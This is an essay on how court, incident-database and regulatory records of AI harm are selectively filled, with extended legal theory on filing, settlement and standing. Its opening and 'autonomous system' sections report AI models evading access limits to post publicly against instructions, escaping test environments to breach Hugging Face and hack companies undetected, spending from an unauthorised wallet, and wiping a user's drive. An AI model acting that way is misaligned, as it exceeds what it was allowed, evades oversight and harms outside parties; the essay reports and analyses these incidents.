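# Selection effects in which AI harms reach courts and regulators first

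## What the records of AI harm are, and what is asked of them

Most public evidence of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from court cases, incident databases and regulators' enforcement actions. These records are incomplete because a harm enters them only if somebody notices it, blames an AI system for it and thinks it worth suing over or writing up. Some harms meet these conditions far more easily than others, so the recorded cases differ from all the cases that occurred. This difference is a selection effect. It matters because judges, legislators and analysts use these records to decide which AI harms are common and which need rules.

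Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it. He took his own life in 2025, and on 26 August his parents sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), an account from the family's side, they allege that the chatbot encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. By the next day, Fortune (2025) had comments from the family's lawyer and from OpenAI, which offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the filing.

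OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a different sort of trouble, which arose inside the company. Staff had an experimental model working on a public contest in training small language models quickly. They told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model got around the limits on its outside access and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI soon closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it. After this and similar incidents, the company paused internal use of the model.

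Nobody was hurt, and the only party with grounds for complaint was OpenAI, which had no one to sue because it had built and run the model itself. A reporter who came across the posting would probably have seen a clever result and no problem, because the model had broken an instruction that only OpenAI's staff knew about.

A death is far graver than a misplaced posting, but that explains only part of the contrast. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI systems under test at Anthropic, another developer, had hacked into three outside companies earlier that year without anyone detecting it. Those companies may have had a good claim all along, but they could not bring it until they knew about the hacks. Internal incidents sometimes become public by other routes. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* relays a press report that an in-house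 agent at Meta posted advice without being told to, after which some engineers gained access to systems that should have been closed to them. Meta said no user data was mishandled, which again leaves no outsider with a reason to sue.

### Who makes the records, and why

A claimant decides whether to sue, usually to get money or an order that the other party stop doing something. The judge writes only as much as the dispute requires. Decided cases are a small part of the docket (the set of lawsuits filed), because most suits end before a judge or jury reaches the merits.

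Researchers also collect these decisions for study. *Beyond Regulation* (Assunção, 2025) covers 500 court and administrative decisions from 39 countries and jurisdictions in which AI played a direct or significant part. The largest group, 92 cases, concerned the legal profession. In one, a Brazilian lawyer had filed a petition with 43 precedents that a generative model had made up. Judges see this kind of failure because it happens in front of them, so its appearance in their decisions doesn't show that it is AI's most common failure.

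Incident databases rely on editors, rather than claimants, to bring harms into the record. The best known, the AI Incident Database, is a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). Its editors work mostly from news articles, collecting scattered reports in one place so that others can learn from them. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reviews the 109 entries added between February and April 2026. A series of them came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, some about events two or three years old, because Atherton had been searching Balkan news and fact-checking sites for incidents that earlier searches had missed. A reader who mistook the entry dates for incident dates would wrongly infer a surge of incidents in the Balkans. Atherton calls the work "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality".

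The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies more on machines. In one of its entries, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an AI system wrote the summary, and a further note explains why the event counts as an incident or a hazard.

The enforcement record consists of actions by consumer protection agencies, data protection authorities and, in the United States, state attorneys general, who are their states' chief legal officers. They choose their targets, and they act to enforce particular statutes and deter other companies. Some of their actions are lawsuits, which also appear on court dockets. It makes sense to count these as enforcement because a public official, rather than an injured person, decided to bring them.

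### How a lawsuit runs

Procedure varies between countries. American procedure matters most here because the chatbot suits that have drawn the most attention are in American courts.

The claimant files a complaint, which gives their account of what happened and which laws the defendant broke. It is normally public from the first day, so it can make news long before anyone has tested its allegations. The defendant usually replies with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would offer a remedy, so a claim that fails at this stage ends before the court has examined any evidence.

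If the claim survives, the parties move to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents and witnesses answer questions under oath. This can be the most valuable stage for outsiders because a company's internal test results may become public, although judges often let the parties keep such material confidential. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no real dispute of fact. Otherwise the case goes to trial, and the loser may appeal.

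An appeal court's decision on a point of law is precedent, which lower courts in the same jurisdiction must follow. A trial judge's ruling can persuade other judges but does not bind them. Parties can also settle at any stage, often confidentially and without admitting fault, and a settlement sets no precedent.

Few chatbot cases have got far along this path. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) found that by 25 October 2026 there had been one substantive ruling and a group of settlements, and that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The review was published by an app company and covers only federal dockets and attorneys general's websites.

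Most claims for injury belong to tort, the law of civil wrongs. To win in negligence a claimant must prove four things, each on the balance of probabilities:

- the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care;
- the defendant fell short of it;
- that failure caused the harm, and closely enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible;
- the claimant suffered damage of a kind that courts compensate.

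A product liability claimant can prove a defect in the design or warnings instead of carelessness, but must still prove causation and damage. According to Tech Policy Press's summary of their complaint, the Raines allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked proper warnings, that OpenAI was negligent, and that these failures caused Adam's death. They also allege deceptive business practices under a California statute. The damage in their case is clear, but causation will probably be harder to prove. A claim over the GitHub posting would fail for lack of damage, so a court would not need to consider duty.

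Courts also recognize only some kinds of harm. In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, Solow-Niederman (2024) cites a finding by the privacy scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove that judges tend to credit only "visceral and vested" harms. Her example is a suit against GitHub over a coding assistant. The judge dismissed the privacy claims in 2023 because the claimants had not identified the private information at stake.

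A regulator can often sue without an injured person coming forward. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, in separate suits with shared counsel and long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. Under consumer protection statutes, an official can generally challenge a misleading claim without proving that it injured a particular customer, and can seek penalties and court orders as well as money for victims. Many officials can also demand documents before they sue. The complaints cite harm to people, especially children, but they also cite "rogue" agents, using OpenAI's own admissions about a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Iowa added a separate count on how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

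### Three claims that are easy to run together

None of the people who make these records set out to measure harm. Others then use the records as if they had, and an argument from there to a gap in the law makes three claims:

1. The records are unrepresentative: the mix of harms in them differs from the mix that occurs.
2. Rules follow the records: judges, legislators and regulators make rules for the harms that the records contain, and give less attention to the rest.
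3. Risks from advanced autonomous systems are therefore under-represented, in the records, in the rules or in both.

Unrepresentative records need not lead to lopsided rules, though the link is close for law that judges make. Solow-Niederman points out that a court makes law whenever it adopts a general principle to settle a dispute, and that the threat of liability changes the conduct of companies that were never in the case. She sees some good in this, since lawsuits can put a problem on the public agenda when legislators are deadlocked. But she worries that unusual facts can yield a bad general rule, and that the early claimants came largely from lucrative trades. Most of the 14 generative AI suits she studied, all filed by 1 October 2023, were about intellectual property. Legislatures, by contrast, can act on forecasts, expert testimony or lobbying and ignore court cases altogether, so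 only the statutes themselves can show whether they follow the cases.

Rules could also follow skewed records closely without neglecting autonomous systems. The records might instead be missing other harms, such as bias in hiring software that rejected applicants never find out about. Autonomous systems could even be over-represented, because a model that breaks out of its test environment is more newsworthy than a badly calibrated credit score.

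The "therefore" is also a separate claim. Legislators may have written little about autonomous systems because the subject is hard to draft for, or because companies lobbied against it. In that case, better records would not change that.

### What counts as a risk from an advanced autonomous system

An advanced autonomous system is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps with little human direction. Developers usually call such systems agents, though they also use the word for simpler tools. The relevant risks are unauthorised actions by agents, loss of control, and large-scale damage done by or through agents.

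Unauthorised action is the best-documented kind of AI harm. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on a disclosure page that OpenAI set up after the Hugging Face breach. All are cases of misalignment, which she explains as a model failing to follow instructions or doing what its developer had not authorised and would not have wanted. In one, on 26 June, a model under test came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it. OpenAI found out in September, and delays of months were typical. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider field yet has a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The public record of such events therefore depends heavily on what companies look for and choose to publish.

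Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its developer's or operator's direction and they cannot readily stop it. The GitHub posting does not qualify, because OpenAI could close the posting and pause the model once staff noticed. The boundary is less clear when a system acts unnoticed for weeks, because no one can stop it until someone notices.

Damage "by" agents means that they act without anyone directing the attack, while damage "through" them means that a person uses them as a tool. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was damage by agents, though not yet on a large scale. According to the OECD summary, two OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face and four other platforms. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend. Hugging Face could tell that an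 agent was responsible but could not identify the model until OpenAI came forward. Atherton lists a case of damage through agents, in which someone reportedly got Anthropic's Claude to help steal Mexican government data.

Many small mishaps also fit the definition. In another of Atherton's entries, a coding agent wiped a user's drive while clearing a cache, which was an unauthorised action even though it posed no threat to civilisation. Robotaxis are hard to classify because they act with little direction but within one narrow task. Atherton files them separately, which seems the better choice.

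### Why "under-represented" needs a number

Calling a risk under-represented means comparing its share of the records with the share of harm it ought to account for, and the records provide only the first. In Atherton's batch of 109 entries, 7 (about 6%) concern failures of agents and workflow software, 22 (20%) concern scams with synthetic media, and 9 (8%) concern chatbots and AI companions. A few of the 5 cybersecurity entries also involve agents, so 6% is an undercount. To show that agents and workflow software are under-represented, an analyst has to state and defend the share of harm they ought to account for.

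The natural yardstick is expected harm: the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, added up over all harms. Suppose, with invented figures, that everyday AI harms cost 100 units a year, and that the only serious harm from autonomous systems is a catastrophe that would cost 10,000 units and has a probability *p* of happening in any year. The autonomous systems' share of expected harm is then

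10,000*p* ÷ (100 + 10,000*p*).

If *p* is 1 in 100, the share is 50%. At 1 in 1,000 it is about 9%, and at 1 in 10,000 about 1%. On these figures, an analyst who puts *p* above roughly 1 in 1,500 will find 6% of the database too little, and one who puts it lower will find 6% too much, even if they agree on every entry. The database can do little to settle this disagreement, because a catastrophe that has not happened leaves no entry, and near misses give only indirect evidence of how likely one is.

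Rules are also hard to count. One statute that binds every large developer may matter more than twenty on deepfakes, so a share of the rules has to reflect their reach as well as their number. The estimate of *p* can be a range, which probably has to be wide for autonomous systems. Analysts should make this estimate before counting, since an analyst who has already seen the 6% can always find a value to suit.

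## Checking which disputes are filed, settled and decided

Before a harm can become a legal dispute, the injured person has to recognise the injury, hold somebody else responsible for it, and ask them for a remedy. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, called these steps naming, blaming and claiming. The claim becomes a dispute if the other side refuses it, offers less or stalls. Only some disputes become lawsuits, and judges decide only some of those.

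### From injury to claim

People can be injured without "naming" the injury, which means recognizing that they have been harmed. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Their lung disease, asbestosis, became a basis for compensation claims only when they came to see their breathlessness as a problem. Naming is hard to study because asking workers about their symptoms may alert them to the injury. Felstiner and colleagues suggest using aggregate figures instead. If a dose of radiation gives cancer to 30% of the people exposed, and only 10% of those exposed know they are ill, two-thirds of the victims have yet to name their injury. The same calculation would work for an AI harm if somebody knew how often it occurred, but for most AI harms nobody does.

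AI harms can drop out at each step. The three companies that Anthropic's systems hacked could not at first name their injury, and Hugging Face could not at first say whose agent to blame. A job applicant whom hiring software turned down knows about the rejection but may not know that software was involved, and so may not blame it. A death that follows months of chatbot conversations passes the first two steps more easily, because the family knows about the death and there may be a written log of what the chatbot told the user.

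Most potential disputes end at these early steps, according to Felstiner and colleagues. Many people never realize they have been injured, or they complain to friends rather than to whoever was responsible. People who blame themselves are less likely to complain at all, so the records probably leave out many users who followed a chatbot's bad advice. Lawyers then filter the complaints that reach them. The article describes a study of consumer complaints in which lawyers typically persuaded clients that their grievance was minor, had no remedy or was not worth pursuing.

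Publicity can also encourage people to come forward. A woman in Chicago described on television how she had won damages from the police for strip-searching her during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women then telephoned the station with similar stories. These incidents had already happened, but her victory led the women to see them as a grievance they could voice rather than a source of shame. A run of similar lawsuits may therefore reflect publicity about the first one as much as any increase in the harm.

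Real disputes are less orderly than the three steps suggest. Hammerslev, in *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, drew on 572 articles that apply or cite the framework and found many sorting mechanisms that operate before a legal dispute begins. The legal and political setting mattered a good deal, as did the people the injured person talked to about the problem. A claimant who reaches court must still establish causation and standing (the requirement that a person who sues show a concrete injury of their own).

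### Who files a lawsuit

Fewer than 10% of people injured by medical malpractice or defective products take legal action. Eisenberg and Farber (1996) start from this finding in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* and explain it by the money, time, stress and confrontation that suing involves. People vary a great deal in how much they mind these burdens. They sue only if the expected value of the suit outweighs the burdens for them, so those who file are mostly people who find litigation unusually bearable.

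The spread of these costs matters as well as the average. Suppose 100 people each have a claim with an expected value of $50,000, and suing would cost each of them $60,000, including the stress. None of them would sue. If suing instead cost half of them $20,000 and the other half $100,000, the average would still be $60,000, but fifty people would sue. These fifty would also sue over a claim worth only $25,000, and they have less reason than most to settle before trial.

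Eisenberg and Farber tested this idea on about 218,000 suits filed in American federal courts between 1986 and 1994. They assumed that individuals vary more than companies in their taste for litigation, because companies have to watch their profits. If so, individual claimants should go to trial more often than companies and win less often. Individuals took 4.1% of their suits to trial, against 3.0% for companies. Where the data recorded a winner, individuals won 61% of their suits and companies 84%. At trial, individuals won 59% and companies 65%.

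Part of this gap arises because companies bring different kinds of suit, such as foreclosures, which claimants almost always win. After allowing for the type of case, the study found individuals only about 5% more likely than companies to go to trial. It also left out personal injury suits, because companies rarely bring them, so it did not test the kind of case the Raines have brought. Still, the general point probably applies to chatbot cases. The people who have sued chatbot companies are likely to be unusual in their readiness to litigate as well as in what happened to them.

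### Why repeat players choose their cases

The two sides of a lawsuit often want different things from it. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, distinguished one-shotters, who rarely go to court, from repeat players, who expect many similar cases. An accident victim is usually a one-shotter, for whom a single case may matter enormously. An insurance company is a repeat player, which has little at stake in any one claim and can plan for the many that will follow.

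A repeat player therefore cares about the rule a case sets as well as the money. Galanter expected repeat players to settle cases where they feared an unfavourable rule, and to fight or appeal those likely to produce a favourable one. A one-shotter has no future cases to protect, so it will usually accept payment and give up the chance of a favourable rule. Over time, precedents come to favour the repeat player, even if every judge is impartial.

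His example comes from a study of American car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under a statute known as the Good Faith Act. A manufacturer might spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case that it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted guidance for the future. It could settle the cases in which the facts favoured the dealer and fight the rest. Individual dealers mostly wanted money, so they accepted the settlements, and the courts saw cases that favoured the manufacturers.

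OpenAI is now in a similar position, facing claims from families and state governments. Some of its opponents are repeat players too. A state attorney general expects to bring more cases and wants to establish a legal rule, so a private settlement is less attractive. Law firms that represent many families can compare offers, and Galanter noted that settlements acquire a kind of precedent value when claimants' lawyers share such information.

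Galanter conceded other limits. Most lawsuits are decided on their facts and don't change the legal rule. Company lawyers sometimes take a large case to trial because settling it would hurt their careers. Some claimants also want a ruling more than a payment, though he thought they were uncommon in the United States. In a survey of Detroit residents, 31% of those with a discrimination problem said they had wanted justice or vindication of their rights, compared with none of those with a landlord-tenant problem. Galanter also cited a lawyer whose client, a Mr Lin, refused to negotiate a settlement, and the judge appointed a psychiatrist to examine Mr Lin.

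Repeat players may also have a reason not to settle because, as *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead* points out, giving in too easily can raise the demands in the next case. A company's choice to fight or settle is therefore only weak evidence of whether it expected to win or feared the rule a court might set.

Scholars disagree about how well the theory has held up. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* finds that a large body of research confirms the success of repeat players, though much of it compares organisations with individuals. *A Classic at 25* (1999) objects that nobody has yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation. Both could be right, since organisations might win because they are richer or bring stronger cases.

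### When a case goes to trial

A simple inequality makes the choice between settlement and trial more precise. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, took it from earlier economists and built a theory on it. The claimant will not accept less than they expect to gain from a trial, after costs. The defendant will not pay more than it expects a trial to cost it, including legal fees. The case goes to trial only if the claimant's minimum demand exceeds the defendant's maximum offer:

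Pp·J − Cp > Pd·J + Cd

- Pp is the claimant's estimate of the probability that the claimant will win.
- Pd is the defendant's estimate of that same probability.
- J is the sum the court will award if the claimant wins.
- Cp and Cd are what a trial would cost the claimant and the defendant. Settling is treated as free.

For example, suppose a claimant sues for $1 million and a trial would cost each side $150,000. The claimant puts the chance of winning at 0.6, and the defendant puts it at 0.2. The claimant would settle for no less than 0.6 × $1 million − $150,000, or $450,000. The defendant would pay no more than 0.2 × $1 million + $150,000, or $350,000. No sum is acceptable to both, so the case goes to trial.

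Rearranging the inequality gives Pp − Pd > (Cp + Cd)/J. In the example, the two estimates differ by 0.4 and the combined costs are 0.3 of the award, so the case goes to trial. Cases therefore go to trial when the two sides disagree enough about the claimant's chances. If both sides put those chances at 90%, the case settles, however terrible the facts, so trials can leave out some of the clearest wrongs.

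Now suppose the defendant faces many similar claims, so that losing this one would cost it $3 million in all. Its maximum offer rises to 0.2 × $3 million + $150,000, or $750,000. The claimant would still take $450,000, so the case settles for an amount in between and sets no precedent. The same would happen if losing cost the defendant any amount above $1.5 million.

The same defendant would still fight a case it felt sure of winning. If it put the claimant's chances at 2%, it would offer at most $210,000, and the case would go to trial even with $3 million at risk. This example fits Galanter's pattern, but a claimant who badly wants a ruling can break it. Someone who valued a win at $2 million, for the principle as well as the money, would refuse anything below $1.05 million, including the $750,000 offer.

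This reasoning assumes that the parties will always settle when a sum acceptable to both exists. Klerman and Lee (2025) single out that assumption as far from obvious in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. Real negotiators sometimes hold out for too much and end up in court.

### The prediction that claimants win half their trials

Priest and Klein are best known for predicting that, under certain conditions, claimants will win about 50% of the cases that go to trial. In their model, every dispute is a point on a line, placed according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. In a negligence case, the less care the defendant took, the further to the right the case lies. The claimant wins every case to the right of the standard and loses the rest. Both sides know where the standard is but can only estimate where their own case lies, and their errors follow a bell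 curve.

If the claimant's estimate falls exactly on the standard, the claimant sees a 50% chance of winning. If the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation (a usual measure of the size of the errors) further left, the defendant puts the claimant's chance at 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If both estimates were two standard deviations further left, the claimant would see a chance of about 2% and the defendant about 0.1%, a gap of about 2 points. With the costs in the earlier example, the parties go to trial only if the gap exceeds 30 points. The first case therefore goes to trial and the second settles, although the parties disagree about the facts by the same amount in both.

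Trials therefore cluster around the legal standard, where the outcome is hardest to predict. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the cluster narrows and the claimants' win rate approaches 50%, regardless of what the law requires or the mix of disputes. If one side has more at stake, its win rate approaches a figure above 50% instead.

Priest and Klein argued for this with graphs and simulations. Lee and Klerman gave a formal proof 32 years later in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (2016), where they separated six claims in the original article and worked through the mathematics of five. The 50% result holds in the limit as the parties' errors shrink towards zero. When the errors are larger, whether selection pulls the win rate closer to 50% depends on the mix of disputes. The sixth claim was that nothing about the law or the judges can be inferred from win rates, which they had already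 shown in 2014 to be generally false.

Real litigation is probably far from the limit. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, and say that in other countries it is often 20% or lower. If so many disputes fail to settle, the parties' estimates cannot be very accurate. Priest and Klein saw that about 1% of American cases went to trial and inferred that the rest settled, but judges end many cases on motions before trial.

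Later models assume that the parties have unequal information, and they often predict something different. If only the defendant knows whether it was at fault, defendants who expect to lose accept the claimant's offer, and those who expect to win go to trial. Claimants then win a smaller share of trials than they would if every case were tried. This may fit AI companies quite well, because they hold test results and internal messages that outsiders see only through discovery. But unequal stakes would also produce a low win rate, so the win rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

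Forty years later, Klerman and Lee find only modest support for the 50% prediction. Most studies find a different win rate, though many of them lack data on settlements or ignore unequal stakes. The evidence on stakes is also thin. In one study they cite, claimants won 3.8% less often when the defendant had more to lose, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, inferred that stakes are higher for defendants in tort cases and for claimants in contract and property cases.

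The broader claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has much better support. Perhaps the best test comes from a study of medical malpractice in which experts reviewed insurers' files on both settled and tried claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Someone who looked only at trials would therefore think malpractice claims were weaker than they were.

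Win rates can still be useful under selection, because analysts can learn things from a change in the rate over time that they cannot learn from its level. Another study that Klerman and Lee discuss looked at employment discrimination suits during recessions, when dismissed workers have more trouble finding new jobs and may sue on weaker grounds. Claimants won less often at trial in those years, so the drop in case quality was visible despite the selection.

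### Evidence against selection from New York

Settlement amounts are usually secret, but since 1957 New York's courts have required lawyers who work for a share of the client's winnings to report how each case ended and for how much. Helland, Klerman and colleagues got the court's permission to study 292,689 of these reports from 2004 to 2013 for *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (2017). Clients settled 84% of the cases and abandoned 13%, and only 1.3% ended in a trial or another ruling. Almost half the cases ended before anyone filed a lawsuit, so a researcher working from court dockets would have missed them.

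The average settlement was $89,168. The average judgment was $92,534, including the 71% of decided cases in which the claimant got nothing. The simplest reading is that the decided cases were much like the settled ones, because settlements should have averaged clearly more than judgments if defendants had been settling the strong claims and fighting the weak ones.

Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, built a model that would produce this result. In it, each side misjudges the likely damages by a random percentage that doesn't depend on the size of the claim, so a $10,000 claim is as likely to reach trial as a $1 million one. But they also showed that more general versions of the standard selection models fit the same data. For instance, large claims might settle more often while defendants' greater bargaining power keeps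 settlement payments down, and the two effects could cancel out in the averages.

These data are a good reason not to assume that selection is always strong. They are less useful for studying precedent, because they compare cases by value. Half the settlements were for $12,000 or less, and a defendant that settled one case in a thousand to avoid a dangerous precedent would barely change the average. The reports also begin when somebody hires a lawyer, so they miss any selection at the earlier stages of naming and blaming. Klerman and Lee both worked on the second New York paper, and one of them also worked on the first. They regard the result as unusual and say that nearly all the other evidence points to some selection.

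Claims per head in the New York data were highest in poor areas such as Harlem and the Bronx. Helland and colleagues suggest that poor people may suffer more injuries, or that a payment of a few thousand dollars may give them more reason to hire a lawyer. The number of claims alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a count of AI lawsuits has the same problem.

### Questions to ask of a set of decided cases

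An analyst who has only the decisions can still learn a lot about the missing disputes by asking who settled, who had more at stake and who was able to wait.

An analyst can find out which suits settled by tracing every suit on the docket to its outcome, and can then compare the complaints in settled cases with those in decided ones. If the most serious allegations mostly ended in settlement, as in the suits that several families brought against the chatbot company Character.AI, the decisions will understate them. When a company settles after losing a motion to dismiss, other judges can still read that ruling, but an earlier settlement prevents the court from issuing one. The docket also omits claims that settled before anyone filed suit, and the New York figures suggest that there can be a great many of them.

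A defendant often has more at stake than the sum in the complaint, so the analyst should count the similar claims pending against it and ask whether a loss would force it to change a product that millions of people use. If the defendant has much more to lose than the claimant, a low win rate for claimants is poor evidence that their claims were weak. The analyst should also check who is suing, because a public official or a campaigning organisation may refuse a payment that an injured person would accept. Their cases are therefore more likely to reach a decision and may be over-represented among the precedents.

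Some parties can wait for a trial more easily than others. Galanter cites research which found that insurers overpaid small car-accident claims and underpaid large ones, and he suggests that claimants with large claims were accepting a discount for delay and risk. Delay can make a case settle that would otherwise go to trial. The $1 million claim with equal stakes went to trial because the claimant would accept no less than $450,000 and the defendant would pay no more than $350,000. If the trial is three years away, a claimant with bills to pay might discount at 20% a year, so that $120 next year is worth $100 today. The expected $600,000 is then worth about $347,000, and after costs the claimant would accept about $197,000. A defendant that discounts at 5% a year would pay up to about $323,000, so the case settles. With the same injury and the same law, a claimant with savings would have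 gone on to a decision.

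## Checking which AI harms anyone can sue over

Settlement removes only claims that somebody could have brought, and many AI harms never give anyone a claim. A claimant needs an injury of their own, a law that covers it and proof that the defendant caused it. The case must also be worth a lawyer's time and survive the company's legal defences. Even then it can fail because the claimant can't get the evidence or the defendant can't pay. Claims over different AI harms fail at different points.

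### Who can be a claimant

Some harms affect everybody a little. If AI-written text makes search results less reliable, each reader loses a few minutes, and no single reader loses enough to justify a lawsuit. Solow-Niederman lists the failure to redress collective harms among the drawbacks of leaving AI law to the courts.

A person who can point to an injury still needs standing to sue, and the Supreme Court took a strict view of which injuries are concrete enough in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly labelled 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Court let those people claim damages for the false label. The other 6,332 could not, because the label had stayed in TransUnion's files and the risk that TransUnion would disclose it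 was not a concrete injury.

Courts rarely compensate risk alone in other settings either, for practical reasons. Suppose an AI product exposes 1,000 people to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million. A court could award each person their expected loss of $1,000, but about 999 would never come to harm, and the one who did would get far too little. The court would also have to estimate the probability, which for AI is often guesswork. If it waits instead, the one victim can sue for the full $1 million, and the company pays the same total. As exceptions, some states make polluters pay for medical check-ups after toxic exposure, and a judge can order someone to stop conduct that threatens imminent harm. But waiting works only if the victim can still sue afterwards and the company can still pay.

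State courts do not have to follow the federal standing rule, which may be why the lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach is in a California state court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards.

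The group will probably have to explain why it, rather than Hugging Face, is entitled to sue. California also limits who can sue; for example, its unfair competition law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. Campaigning organisations have trouble in federal court too. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a suit over tenant-screening software in which an appeals court dismissed a fair housing group's claims for lack of standing.

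### A legal rule and a causal link

The claimant also needs a cause of action, meaning a legal rule that entitles them to a remedy. Older statutes cover some of what agents do. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a hacked company sue if the intrusion cost it at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating. Hugging Face could probably show losses that large. But the relevant parts of the statute require intent, and the two sides would argue over whose intent matters when nobody told the agents to break in.

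A claim can fail on causation even when the harm is certain. Suppose hiring software raises the rejection rate among qualified older applicants from 50% to 60%. Out of 1,000 such applicants, it rejects 600, including 500 who would have been rejected anyway. The other 100 missed an interview because of the software, but any one of the 600 has only a 1 in 6 chance of being among them, and the balance of probabilities requires more than 50%. Discrimination law eases the problem by letting claimants challenge the difference in rates, but ordinary negligence law generally does not.

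Companies also argue that a person made the decision and the software only advised. In the tenant-screening case, CoreLogic's software flagged Carmen Arroyo's son over a 2014 shoplifting charge that never led to a conviction. The landlord had set the software to show its leasing staff only that a record existed. Arroyo sued in 2018 and the case went to trial, but in 2026 the appeals court upheld the ruling for CoreLogic on her housing discrimination claim because the causal link was too weak.

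This argument may be less useful to the developer of an autonomous system, because there are fewer people to blame. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection system called MiDAS from October 2013 to August 2015 with no human taking part in its decisions. Officials later argued that MiDAS, rather than any person, was responsible for what happened to claimants. A federal appeals court rejected this because the officials had implemented the system and knowingly enforced its invalid decisions.

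In a suicide case, the user's own act comes between the chatbot and the death. Courts traditionally held that suicide broke the chain of causation, though they made exceptions. Families try to overcome this by arguing that the product's design led to the death, as a mother does in the suit covered by CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

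### Why fixed damages attract lawyers

Injured people often pay their lawyer a share of the winnings, commonly a third. A lawyer who takes a $30,000 claim with an even chance of success would earn about $5,000 on average, which is unlikely to cover the cost of having an expert examine an algorithm.

Statutory damages, which are sums fixed by law, change how much a person can recover. A copyright owner who registered the work in time can usually claim between $750 and $30,000 per work without proving a loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Illinois's biometric privacy law, which covers data such as face scans and fingerprints, sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that people can sue under it without any injury beyond the violation itself. California's wiretap law sets damages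 of $5,000 per violation, according to Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026).

If a dental chain's website chatbot records conversations without proper consent, a visitor who asked about opening hours has lost nothing measurable. But 2,000 visitors with the same claim can ask for $10 million between them, and a lawyer taking a third could earn more than $3 million. Baker Botts, a law firm that advises companies on these risks, found that wiretap suits over chatbots rose from 2 in 2021 to 30 in 2025. The defendants were insurers, dental practices, universities and other businesses with chatbots on their websites, rather than the chatbots' developers.

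The number of such suits therefore depends heavily on which violations legislators have set damages for. California passed its wiretap law, which sets such damages, in 1967 with telephones in mind. Its law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, sets damages of $1,000 per violation for another consumer harm. Statutes generally set no damages for an AI agent that ignores its instructions, so the plaintiff has to prove a loss.

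### When many people can sue together

In a class action, a few claimants sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so thousands of small claims can share the cost of one set of experts. A judge must first find that the claims raise common questions. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who alleged discrimination in pay and promotion, largely because individual store managers had discretion over these decisions. If a single algorithm had made these decisions, the women could have tested it, and the result would have mattered to every claim.

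Two Black homeowners are now trying something like this against their insurer, State Farm, alleging that its software slowed the handling of Black customers' claims. They rely on a survey of about 800 policyholders, in which Black customers were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. State Farm has nearly two dozen tools for sorting claims and spotting fraud, but it says its employees decide each claim individually. If the judge accepts that, the plaintiffs will have the same problem as the women in the Wal-Mart case.

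Plaintiffs can form a class most easily when using the tool is itself illegal. One job applicant argued that the pharmacy chain CVS had broken a Massachusetts ban on lie detector tests by using AI to assess honesty in video interviews. On that theory, every applicant who took the test had the same claim, whatever score the software gave them.

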